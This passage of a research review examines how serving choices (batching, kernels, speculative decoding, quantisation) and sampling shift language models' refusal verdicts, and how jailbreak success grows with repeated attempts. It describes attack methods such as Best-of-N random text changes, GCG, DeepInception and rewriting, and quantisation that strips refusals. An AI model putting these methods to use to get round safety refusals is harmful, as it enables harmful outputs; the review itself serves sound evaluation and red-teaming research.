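Study B extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so the gap in Study A did not generalise. Safety flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. At the highest rate, the safety label would flip for about 12 of the 520 AdvBench prompts.

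The type of alignment training did not predict which models were fragile. Average flip rates for the four training categories were within 0.28 percentage points of one another, although 15 models are too few to rule out a difference. General output instability, meaning how often batching changed a model's text at all, was a much better predictor. Its correlation with the safety flip rate was 0.909 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.97) and stayed between 0.79 and 0.93 when any one model was left out.

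Some correlation is unavoidable, because a phrase list always gives identical texts the same label. The result is still useful because a tester can compare texts without a judge. If batching never changes a model's text, it can't turn the model's refusals into compliance.

### Study C: which requests share the batch

In Study C, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch, using five compositions and 14,250 records. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, so it could have missed a loss of 40 refusals in 1,000 prompts.

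The test was probably even weaker than that figure suggests. The server used continuous batching, which adds new requests and removes finished ones during generation, so requests sent together may not run together. Kadadekar could confirm a shared batch in only 22.1% of cases. In the worst case, where the requests shared a batch in none of the other cases, a true effect of about 21 points would appear as 4.7 points in the full data.

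The few flips that did occur were lopsided. Of 31, 28 went from refusal to compliance.

### Why the flips went in opposite directions

In Study B, most flips were from compliance to refusal (159, compared with 81 from refusal to compliance). In Study A, after automatic rescoring, the flips were close to even, with 26 towards compliance and 18 towards refusal.

The difference between the two counts is the net change in refusals. Study B had a net gain of 78, and Study C had a net loss of 25. In any set of more than about 530 comparisons, a loss of 25 is less than 4.7%, which explains how Study C could have flips mostly in one direction but no detectable overall effect.

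Kadadekar concludes that the direction depends on the set of models. The studies also changed different things, since Study B varied the size of the batch and Study C varied its contents. Scoring may have contributed too, but it is hard to say how much because Kadadekar describes the judge in Study C as a language model in one passage and as pattern matching in another.

Another possible reason is that the flips are not independent. Greedy decoding gives each prompt one fixed baseline response, and a prompt refused at baseline can only flip towards compliance. A prompt on which the model is nearly tied between refusing and complying may therefore flip the same way in several conditions and be counted each time. In Study C, between 89% and 92% of the flips in each of three conditions went towards compliance, which fits totals of 9, 10 and 12 flips. If largely the same prompts flipped in each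 condition, the 31 flips came from only about a dozen prompts.

If 31 flips were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 3 would occur about five times in a million. For 12 flips, a split of at least 11 to 1 would occur about six times in a thousand, which is the probability Kadadekar reports for the most extreme condition. The imbalance justifies a larger test, but it is weak evidence that sharing a batch generally makes models less safe.

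### Study D: removing the suspected cause

For Study D, Kadadekar reran 55 rows from Study A whose labels had appeared to flip, using an H100 GPU. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, but none changed with its batch-invariant kernels. The prompts, weights and GPU were the same in both runs, so the kernels are the likely cause of the flips.

Kadadekar chose the 55 rows because they had flipped before, so the 22 flips do not mean that batching flips 40% of refusals. The selection was necessary because, at a rate of 0.16%, 55 rows chosen at random would contain 0.09 flips on average, and both kinds of kernel would almost certainly have shown none. The other 33 selected rows did not flip again on standard kernels. Some of the earlier flips were perhaps scoring errors, and others may have occurred only under the exact rounding of the original run.

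In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a similar test without this selection, though on capability questions. Qwen3-4B answered 3,380 maths, general knowledge and programming questions twice, with the requests in a different order the second time. On standard kernels, 1.72% of the answers changed between right and wrong, while on batch-invariant kernels the text of every answer was the same in both runs.

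About 6% of grades changed on MATH500, where answers are long, but no more than 0.41% changed on MMLU. Kadadekar found rates closer to the MMLU figure, possibly because the first few tokens often determine whether a response is a refusal.

Batch-invariant kernels make a verdict repeatable, but the response that a nearly tied prompt gets every time may be the harmful one.

### Larger models and speculative decoding

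Most of the models in the four studies have 1 to 3 billion parameters. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested models with 9 and 27 billion, but these models pick an answer from a fixed list instead of writing text. A typical decision is which of 77 kinds of banking enquiry a message contains. Raising the batch size from 1 to 8 changed 0.33% of 2,400 decisions for the smaller model and 0.62% for the larger one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that larger models are less affected by batching.

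Servers also often split larger models across several GPUs, and Study D could not test how this affects the output. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that changing the number of GPUs can alter the output even with batch-invariant kernels.

Speculative decoding is another serving method that could affect refusals. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. At temperature zero, the main model accepts only the tokens it would have chosen, so in exact arithmetic the text stays the same. In practice, the check rounds differently from ordinary generation. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, compared 2,859 pairs of responses generated with and without speculative decoding. The text differed in 267 pairs. The safety label differed in 10, which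 is 0.35% of all pairs, or about 0.7% of the 1,404 pairs that did not come from capability questions. AdvBench refusal rates did not change.

The same paper tests whether an unsafe draft model could influence the main model. Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful responses until it refused only 2% of AdvBench requests by itself, compared with 93% for the original. When it served as the draft for an unmodified 3-billion-parameter model, all 4,006 outputs were byte-identical to those with the ordinary draft. The paper also reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with speculative decoding refused 83.9% of AdvBench requests, but it has no matching run without speculative decoding, so this figure doesn't show whether the method changed the refusal rate.

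### Quantisation changes the model

Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit version, for example, rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. *DriftBench* (Vitale, 2026) groups changes in numerical precision with changes in hardware and software as "infrastructure drift", but for a safety test it is better to keep them separate. Batching changes the rounding during a computation, and the batch can differ each time the model runs. Quantising the weights rounds them once, and every later run uses the same rounded weights, so the result is a different model, just as a different checkpoint is.

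In Rane's experiment, batch-invariant kernels removed every change that came from reordering requests, but quantising the weights to 8 bits still changed 3.43% of graded answers. Running the quantised model again would not average that difference away.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, traced changes in refusal to the exact rounding error from quantization. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B complied more often than its original. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant response, the original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit version 24.2%. Regenerating 100 responses from each original model gave identical text, so the software did not cause these differences.

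If *W* is an original weight matrix and *E* is the error that 4-bit rounding adds, Kaya's test models had weights

$$W_a = W + aE$$

Setting *a* to 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, and setting it to −1 reverses every error. Over values from −1 to 2, compliance changed almost linearly, by −7.2 percentage points per unit of *a* for Llama and +4.6 for Qwen. Random errors of the same size shifted compliance in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. So the shift in the 4-bit model comes from the particular errors in that version, and another 4-bit method can give a different result.

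That helps explain why studies disagree about whether quantisation makes models refuse more or less often. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the 4-bit versions of two small models refused up to 22.4 points more harmless requests, while those of two others refused up to 15.2 points fewer. No 8-bit version showed a significant change.

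The largest drops in refusal rate from quantization are far beyond anything researchers have measured for batching. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell by 62 points with one common 4-bit method (AWQ) and 68 with another (GPTQ). Its text quality scores did not fall, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the change. With a third 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points, as scored by a language-model judge.

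A server can also deliberately change the computation by quantising the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, without changing the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested two 8-bit cache formats in vLLM on Qwen-2.5-7B. One turned 7.1% of the model's refusals into compliance, and the other turned 30.3%. With a 2-bit cache, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 98.4% of its refusals.

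The table compares these effects, but the studies used different prompts and judges, so small differences between rows mean little. A net fall of 68 points in the refusal rate means that at least 68% of prompts flipped.

| Change | Models | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching | three of 1 to 3 billion parameters | about 0.16% of labels after hand review | Kadadekar, Study A |
| Batching | 15, mostly small | 0 to 2.39% of safety labels | Kadadekar, Study B |
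| Batch size 1 to 8 | 9 and 27 billion | 0.33% and 0.62% of decisions | Blagojevich and Sunderland |
| Order of requests | 4 billion | 1.72% of graded answers | Rane |
| Speculative decoding | three of 1.5 to 3 billion | about 0.7% of safety labels | Kadadekar |
| 8-bit weights | 9 and 27 billion | 0.88 to 2.12% of decisions | Blagojevich and Sunderland |
| 4-bit weights | 9 and 27 billion | 3.50 to 5.79% of decisions | Blagojevich and Sunderland |
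| 8-bit cache | 7 billion | 7.1% or 30.3% of refusals lost | Xu and colleagues |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ and GPTQ) | 1 billion | refusal rate down 62 and 68 points | Kadadekar |

Kadadekar therefore recommends testing quantisation first, then testing batching with the exact model, batch setting and kernels that users will get. A test at the largest batch size may miss changes that occur at smaller sizes. In one sweep by Verma, a batch of 8 changed a response while batches of 32 and 128 did not. A later sweep did not reproduce the change.

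A quantised model also has its own unseeded variation. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted identically configured vLLM servers. Between restarts, one kind of 4-bit model changed 0.83% and 0.92% of its decisions at the two sizes, while the unquantised originals changed 0% and 0.17%. A tester who runs each version only once would count those changes as effects of quantisation.

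## How stable are refusals across sampling seeds and temperatures?

Most refusals stay the same when the seed or temperature changes, and a minority of prompts account for nearly all the variation. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), which gave 70,080 responses. On average, about three-quarters of the prompts got the same label all 20 times.

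The prompts were direct requests, without jailbreaks, from AdvBench and HarmBench, another standard set. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each response as a refusal, compliance or partial compliance (limited help with warnings).

### The stability index

If *n* is the number of responses to a prompt that received label *c*, and *N* is the total number of responses, Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share that received the most common label:

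$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

A prompt with 18 refusals and two partial answers has an index of 0.9. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, but a single different label among the 20 counts as a flip.

Depending on the model, 18.4% to 27.7% of prompts flipped, but only 6.7% to 12.0% were unstable. The table shows the percentage of prompts that flipped across the five seeds at each temperature and across all 20 runs.

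| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Average | 7.8 | 13.9 | 16.8 | 19.4 | 24.9 |

A high refusal rate did not mean a model was stable. Qwen 3 refused the most (92.5% of responses) and had the highest flip rate, while Gemma refused the least (78.5%) and had the lowest.

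Higher temperatures produced more flips but not more compliance. Only 3.0% of responses fully complied at temperature 1, the lowest share at any temperature. Larsen suggests that some responses at that setting were too incoherent to be helpful. Another reason may be that a higher temperature makes the model more likely to comply with prompts it usually refuses, but also more likely to refuse prompts it usually answers.

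### Flip rates grow with the number of runs

A flip rate depends on how many times the tester runs each prompt. If a prompt has a 5% chance of getting an unusual label on each run, it will flip in 23% of tests with five runs and in 64% of tests with 20. So the last column of the table would be higher than the others even if temperature had no effect.

Testers often need to know how many verdicts change between two runs, which we can estimate roughly from Larsen's figures. At temperature 1, the average index was 0.942 and 19.4% of prompts flipped, so an average of about 1.5 of a flipped prompt's five labels differed from the most common one. This means about half of these prompts split four to one and half split three to two. Two runs picked at random disagree 40% of the time in a four-to-one split and 60% of the time in a three-to-two split. Two runs at temperature 1 would therefore disagree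 on about half of the flipped prompts, or 10% of all prompts. The same calculation gives about 4% at temperature 0.

### Few prompts go from full refusal to full compliance

Many flips involve the partial label. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals.

Together, these figures show how many prompts moved all the way from one extreme to the other. Every flipped prompt still flips under at least one of the two-way scorings. It flips under both only if the model fully refused at least once and fully complied at least once. The share of such prompts is therefore

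$$17.8\% + 11.4\% - 24.9\% = 4.3\%$$

Over 20 runs, about 4% of prompts received both a full refusal and full compliance. Responses to another 13.5% varied only between refusal and partial help, and responses to 7.1% varied only between partial help and full compliance.

### What causes the flips at temperature zero?

The five seeds at temperature 0 were five repeats of the same greedy computation, but the responses often differed, probably because of rounding. Llama gave byte-identical responses in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 did so for 17.6%.

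The judge also caused some flips. Larsen ran it at its default temperature of 1, so it could give the same text two different labels. Among prompts with five identical responses, the judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. So at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge alone.

The judge probably caused more flips than this, because it can also be inconsistent when the texts differ. If it gave mixed labels at the same rate on Qwen 2.5's other 722 prompts, it would account for about 42 more flips, bringing its total to 51 of the model's 81. The same calculation for Llama attributes only one or two of 45 flips to the judge. So changes in the text explain most of Llama's flips, while the judge may explain more than half of Qwen 2.5's. Larsen could not run this check for the other two models.

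Larsen also labelled the Llama and Qwen 2.5 responses with a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B. Keeping only the responses on which both judges agreed reduced the flip rate across all temperatures from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this filter also removes borderline responses that reflect real variation in the model, so the difference does not measure judge error.

Larsen's 7.8% is much higher than the 0.16% that Kadadekar found for batching after reviewing labels by hand. This is partly because Larsen compared five runs, used three labels and did not correct the judge's mistakes.

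### Copyright and other borderline requests

Requests to reproduce copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 such requests, with an average index of 0.568. Of these, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking prompts, 20% of 30 misinformation prompts and none of 15 self-harm prompts.

The category figures imply 132 unstable prompts in the copyright, hacking and misinformation groups, but the highest total Larsen reports for any model is 125. Perhaps some prompts matched the keywords for two categories. The discrepancy is too small to explain why copyright stands out.

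Larsen attributes the flips on copyright requests to models' uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful, and the models did comply with 45.9% of these requests. The judge may also have had trouble labeling the responses, because a short quotation or a summary does not clearly fit any of the three labels. One copyright prompt received two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven compliant ones. Either way, a test without copyright requests would probably find far fewer flips, so Larsen's rates may not apply to prompts about weapons or malware.

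Within each model, prompts that the model complied with more often had a lower stability index, with rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70. Larsen takes this to mean that models waver on borderline requests. That is plausible, but part of the correlation follows from the definition of the index, because each compliant response to a prompt that the model usually refuses lowers the index.

### How often is a single response representative?

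Larsen checked how often a smaller sample gave the same label as the majority of all 20 responses. For Llama, a single response matched the majority 92.5% of the time, samples of three matched 95.1% of the time, and samples of ten matched 97.8% of the time. Larsen concludes that testers should collect at least three responses per prompt.

These percentages overstate reliability because the smaller samples come from the same 20 responses that determine the majority. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time, and a tester treats the majority result from five runs as the truth. One of those five runs, picked at random, will match the majority 69% of the time, and the majority of all five will always match it. A new sixth run would match it only 50% of the time.

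The 92.5% figure for a single response is Llama's average stability index, so it adds no new information. The two are equal because a response picked at random from the 20 matches the most common label with a probability equal to the index.

The majority label can also obscure occasional compliance. If a model refuses a prompt 18 times and complies twice, the majority label is "refuse". A tester's result could match that label without showing that the model complied 10% of the time, which matters if an attacker can repeat the prompt.

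### Why the average is steadier than single verdicts

A simple case shows how much of this variation cancels in the overall refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 120 of 876 prompts half the time and always gives the same verdict on the rest. Let *p* be the probability that it refuses prompt *i*, and *n* the number of prompts. If the prompts vary independently, the standard deviation of the refusal rate and the expected number of prompts *D* on which two runs disagree are

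$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}, \qquad D = 2\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

Each of the 120 uncertain prompts adds 0.25 to the variance and the others add nothing, so the variance is 30. The standard deviation is √30, or about 5.5 prompts, which is 0.6 percentage points. Two runs disagree on 60 prompts on average, but about 30 change in each direction, so most of the changes cancel.

The same formulas apply to real tests. If two runs disagree on 10% of 876 prompts, as estimated above for temperature 1, the refusal rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. This assumes that verdicts on different prompts vary independently. They may not if the software resets the random generator to the same seed for every prompt, because all the responses would then start from the same random draws and many verdicts could change in the same direction.

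*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, using greedy decoding. Some versions of the prompts disguised the text, for example by replacing letters with lookalike characters. Only 12 to 58% of responses were byte-identical across runs, and 1.0 to 4.3% of verdicts flipped. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts varied by 1 to 6 percentage points over four to eight runs per model.

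Independent flips would produce a range of about this size. At a flip rate of 4.3%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points for each refusal rate and 2.1 for the difference between them. Across eight runs, that difference typically spans almost three standard deviations, or about 6 points. Flips in opposite directions therefore cancel less completely in a small test. With only 100 prompts of each kind, a 5-point difference between two models could come from run-to-run variation alone.

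Average failure rates also change little with temperature. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) ran 90 prompts up to 100 times each on four models. Between temperatures 0 and 0.8, the failure rate stayed about the same for GPT-4o and two small open models. For GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model, it fell from about 8% to 3%. But Broadwater counts incoherent text as a failure, and it accounted for 6.1 points of this model's 7.8% failure rate at temperature 0. A higher temperature may have reduced incoherent output without making the model refuse more.

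Broadwater argues that running each prompt only a few times hides failures. This is true for prompts that fail occasionally, since 100 runs find more of them than three, but more runs don't change the expected average score. Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 with three runs per prompt at temperature 0. With 100 runs per prompt, using the same prompts and temperature, 19.5% of responses failed, which would be a score of 0.876 on the paper's scale. Something other than the number of runs probably caused that gap, perhaps a difference in how the judge scored the responses.

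### Higher temperatures and larger models

Open models keep most of their refusals at temperature 2. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took the prompts that each of seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten new responses to each prompt at temperature 2, excluding very unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent. On average, 91.9% of the new responses were still refusals. But depending on the model, 14.5 to 38.2% of the prompts received at least one coherent response that was not a refusal.

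These results also suggest that a minority of prompts account for most of the failures. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal, 57% of prompts would have at least one failure in ten responses, but the observed shares are much lower. Incoherent responses may explain part of the difference, since they lower the 91.9% figure but don't count as coherent failures.

Howard and colleagues began with prompts that the model had refused, so their 8% figure measures only changes from refusal to compliance. The overall refusal rate did not necessarily fall by 8%, because other prompts may have changed in the opposite direction.

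Most refusals may be stable because the model's activations largely determine them before it generates any text. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the greedy response would be a refusal. It scored at least 0.992 for every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The wording of a refusal is much less stable than the refusal itself. At temperature 2, 43% of Qwen 2.5's responses diverged from the greedy refusal within the first four tokens, yet about 93% of its responses to the same benchmark were refusals.

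Larger models were not consistently more stable. The largest, Qwen3.8-27B, kept 84.0 to 89.1% of its refusals across three sets of prompts, a lower share than most of the smaller models did. Among three Gemma 4 models, the mid-sized one kept 86 to 90%, compared with 93 to 96% for the smallest and 95 to 98% for the largest.

### Closed models

Commercial models' verdicts also vary when a prompt is repeated. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at their default settings. Jordan then sent each refused prompt four more times to the model that had refused it, leaving out the clearly harmful prompts. The repeated verdicts were mixed for 1.9% of these prompts on GPT-5.6 sol, 10.1% on Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates for the other three models were between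 9 and 11%.

These figures depend heavily on the scoring. Jordan used two judges and left out responses on which they disagreed. Counting those responses as non-refusals raises the share to between 21.8% and 34.5% for every model, so Jordan warns against ranking the models. The results also cover only harmless or disputed prompts that a model had refused at least once. Refusals of clearly harmful requests may be more stable.

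The low figure for GPT-5.6 sol may be partly due to its default sampling. In a separate experiment in the same paper, 23.3% of pairs of repeated responses from this model were byte-identical, compared with less than 0.7% for the Anthropic and Google models. Jordan suggests the model's default settings are close to deterministic.

A commercial service can also refuse before the model writes anything. In Jordan's initial test, a separate classifier blocked 794 of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused 790. The repeated test covered only refusals written by the model, so it does not show how consistent the classifier is.

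*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly tested a single prompt, which asked models to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs and in 3 of 20 in a later repeat, a difference that could easily be chance. Even at temperature 0, it refused in some runs and gave a score in others. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its website, but gave a score of 25 every time through the API. Changing the seed would not have revealed this difference, because the model behaved consistently within each setting.

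## Do jailbreak success rates hold when attacks are repeated or rerun?

Giving an attacker more attempts raises a jailbreak's success rate, often by a large amount. Rerunning the same attack with the same number of attempts seems to change the overall rate by only a few percentage points, although the attack succeeds on a partly different set of requests. The rate can change more when other researchers rebuild an attack from its published description, because small software details affect the result.

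### Success within K attempts

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define the attack success rate as the share of harmful requests for which at least one response counts as a success. Let *n* be the number of requests, and let *J* be 1 if the judge labels response *t* to request *i* a success and 0 otherwise. If the attack may collect up to *K* responses per request, then

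$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t\le K} J_{it}$$

*K* is the response budget, the number of responses sampled for each request. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get at least one harmful response within that budget. If every request gets 99 refusals and one harmful response, the rate for a budget of 100 is 100%.

Suppose each response to a request succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, so

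$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 0.01), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. A model that is very likely to refuse a request the first time can therefore be almost certain to comply if the request is repeated enough times.

Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B 50 requests from AdvBench at temperature 0.8, without any jailbreak. None succeeded when the model gave one response per request, but half succeeded at least once when it gave 100. A Qwen3 model judged the responses using criteria from the StrongREJECT rubric, which covers whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

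If every attempt on all 50 requests had the same probability *p* of success, a 50% success rate within 100 attempts would mean a *p* of about 0.7%. A test with one response per request would then have a 71% chance of finding no successes. So 0% and 50% can both be correct results for the same model. Some of the successes may be judging errors, though, which also accumulate over 100 responses.

Extra attempts help only if they can turn out differently. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this variation must come from random changes to the prompt or from randomness in the model or its defences. Resending a fixed prompt with deterministic decoding or a fixed seed produces the same response each time. Nguyen and colleagues list a seed of 0 among their settings, but the jump from 0% to 50% shows that the software did not reset its generator to that seed before every response. If it had,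 the 100 responses would have been nearly identical.

A tester who has already stored some responses can estimate the success rate for a smaller budget without running the model again. If *k* of the *M* stored responses to a request are successes, the chance that a random selection of *K* contains at least one is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{K}\bigg/\binom{M}{K}$$

If one of ten stored responses is a success, a random selection of five has a 50% chance of including it. The earlier formula gives only 41% for the observed 10% success rate, because it allows the same response to be drawn more than once.

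### Repeated sampling as an attack

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) attacked models by repeating a request with small random changes to its text, such as its capitalisation. Their program collects one response to each version and stops when a response counts as harmful or it reaches its limit on attempts. They used 159 requests from HarmBench and checked apparent successes by hand. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unmodified request worked 0.6% of the time, but the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% within 10,000.

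The random changes to the prompt contributed more to the attack's success than token sampling did. With 500 attempts at temperature 1, the attack succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the original text did, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the final success rate on text models by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. An attacker therefore still gets many different attempts at temperature 0, because each one uses a new random version of the prompt.

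A jailbreak prompt that succeeds once often fails when it is sent again. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful text prompts again, 100 times each at temperature 1, they got harmful responses only about 30% of the time. A drop like this is expected when successful prompts are selected from thousands of attempts, since some of them succeeded by luck. One success proves that the model can produce the harmful response, but it is weak evidence of how often the prompt works.

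Many other attacks use nearly all their compute to search for one good prompt, then test it with a single greedy response. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sampled many responses instead. They tested five attacks on four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. With total compute held equal, shifting some of it from searching to sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points.

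Searching clearly improved the prompts in only one of the five attacks, the gradient-based GCG, and improved them slightly in another. If an attack collects a response at every step of its search, some of its success may come from the extra attempts rather than from better prompts.

### Why success rises more slowly than the formula predicts

Beyer and colleagues also repeatedly sent unmodified requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Within 50 attempts, 46% of the requests had succeeded at least once, and within 1,000 attempts, 65% had. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, the 46% figure would imply a chance of about 1.2%, and practically every request would succeed within 1,000 attempts.

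The formula fails here because *p* differs between requests. Easy requests succeed early, so later attempts go to the hard ones. As an extreme case, suppose 10 of 100 requests have a *p* of 0.1 and the other 90 have a *p* of zero. The average *p* is 0.01, so the formula predicts a 60% success rate after 90 attempts, but the true rate cannot exceed 10%. In general, applying the formula to the average *p* gives an upper limit on the average success rate, because equal increases in *p* add less and less to 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

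Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. But for most models, the average over all requests shrank much more slowly, following a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens when enough requests have a per-attempt success probability *p* close to zero.

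A simple case shows how. Suppose *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of requests still unbroken after *K* attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^K\,dp = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

If the probability *p* that a single attempt succeeds is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across requests, 10% of requests remain unbroken after 9 independent attempts and 1% after 99. If every request had a *p* of 0.5, only 0.2% would remain unbroken after 9. More generally, if the density of *p* near zero is proportional to *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, the unbroken share after *K* attempts eventually falls in proportion to *K*<sup>−*b*</sup>. The even spread is the case *b* = 1.

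Llama 3 8B was an exception because its success rate rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack broke this model on every request within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average down. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law, and argues that the faster rise at large budgets is consistent with the limited size of the test sets. Once attacks have succeeded on all but the hardest request in a finite set, the average can only follow that request's exponential curve.

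The spread of *p* also determines how well a small test predicts a large attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From *m* attempts per request, they predict the success rate for a larger budget *K* as

$$\text{ASR}_K \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_m)\left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

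where *α* is a parameter of the fitted distribution that is small when many requests are very hard. If 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 88%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, with 159 HarmBench requests. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula, had an average error of 12.0 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. But a request with a 0.2% chance of success on each attempt has an 82% chance of failing all 100 attempts, and an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

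The Beta distribution implies that every request eventually succeeds, so its forecasts will be too high if a model refuses some requests no matter how often an attacker tries.

### When a different budget reverses a ranking

Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on how many attempts each gets. Feng and colleagues compared random text changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreak suffixes, on GPT-4.1-mini. Random changes succeeded on fewer requests at first, but on more by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, according to one of the two judges.

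Sampling more responses per prompt can also change which model looks safer. In experiments by Beyer and colleagues, GCG with one response per prompt succeeded on 20% of requests for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses per prompt, it succeeded on 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama, so Llama looked safer even though neither model had changed. Attack rankings can change between training runs as well.

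Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna-7B when they compared DeepInception, which puts every request into the same fictional template, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request.

| Setting | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches, up to 25 responses) |
| Changed | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search, up to five responses) |

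Rewriting went from a 32-point lead to a 50-point deficit. It had both fewer responses and fewer separate searches, which meant fewer starting points, so the change can't be attributed to the smaller response budget alone. The attacks also used different amounts of compute despite equal response limits, because rewriting also uses the model to revise and check its prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, and they do not claim statistical significance. If outcomes on the 50 requests are independent, each of these differences has a standard error of at most about 10 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reversal, but the exact size of either gap is uncertain.

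DeepInception's results also show the effect of variation between requests. If every request had a *p* of 0.32, five responses per request should have raised the attack's success rate to 85%, but it reached only 66%.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the budget and sampling as many responses to the unmodified requests as to the attack. Otherwise, a reader can't tell how much of the success comes from the jailbreak and how much from asking several times.

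*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar idea to variants of an attack. It recommends reporting the best variant's success rate, the average across variants, and the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. If two variants each succeed on 40 of 100 requests, an attacker who tries both could succeed on anywhere from 40 to 80, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

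### How the definition of success changes the winner

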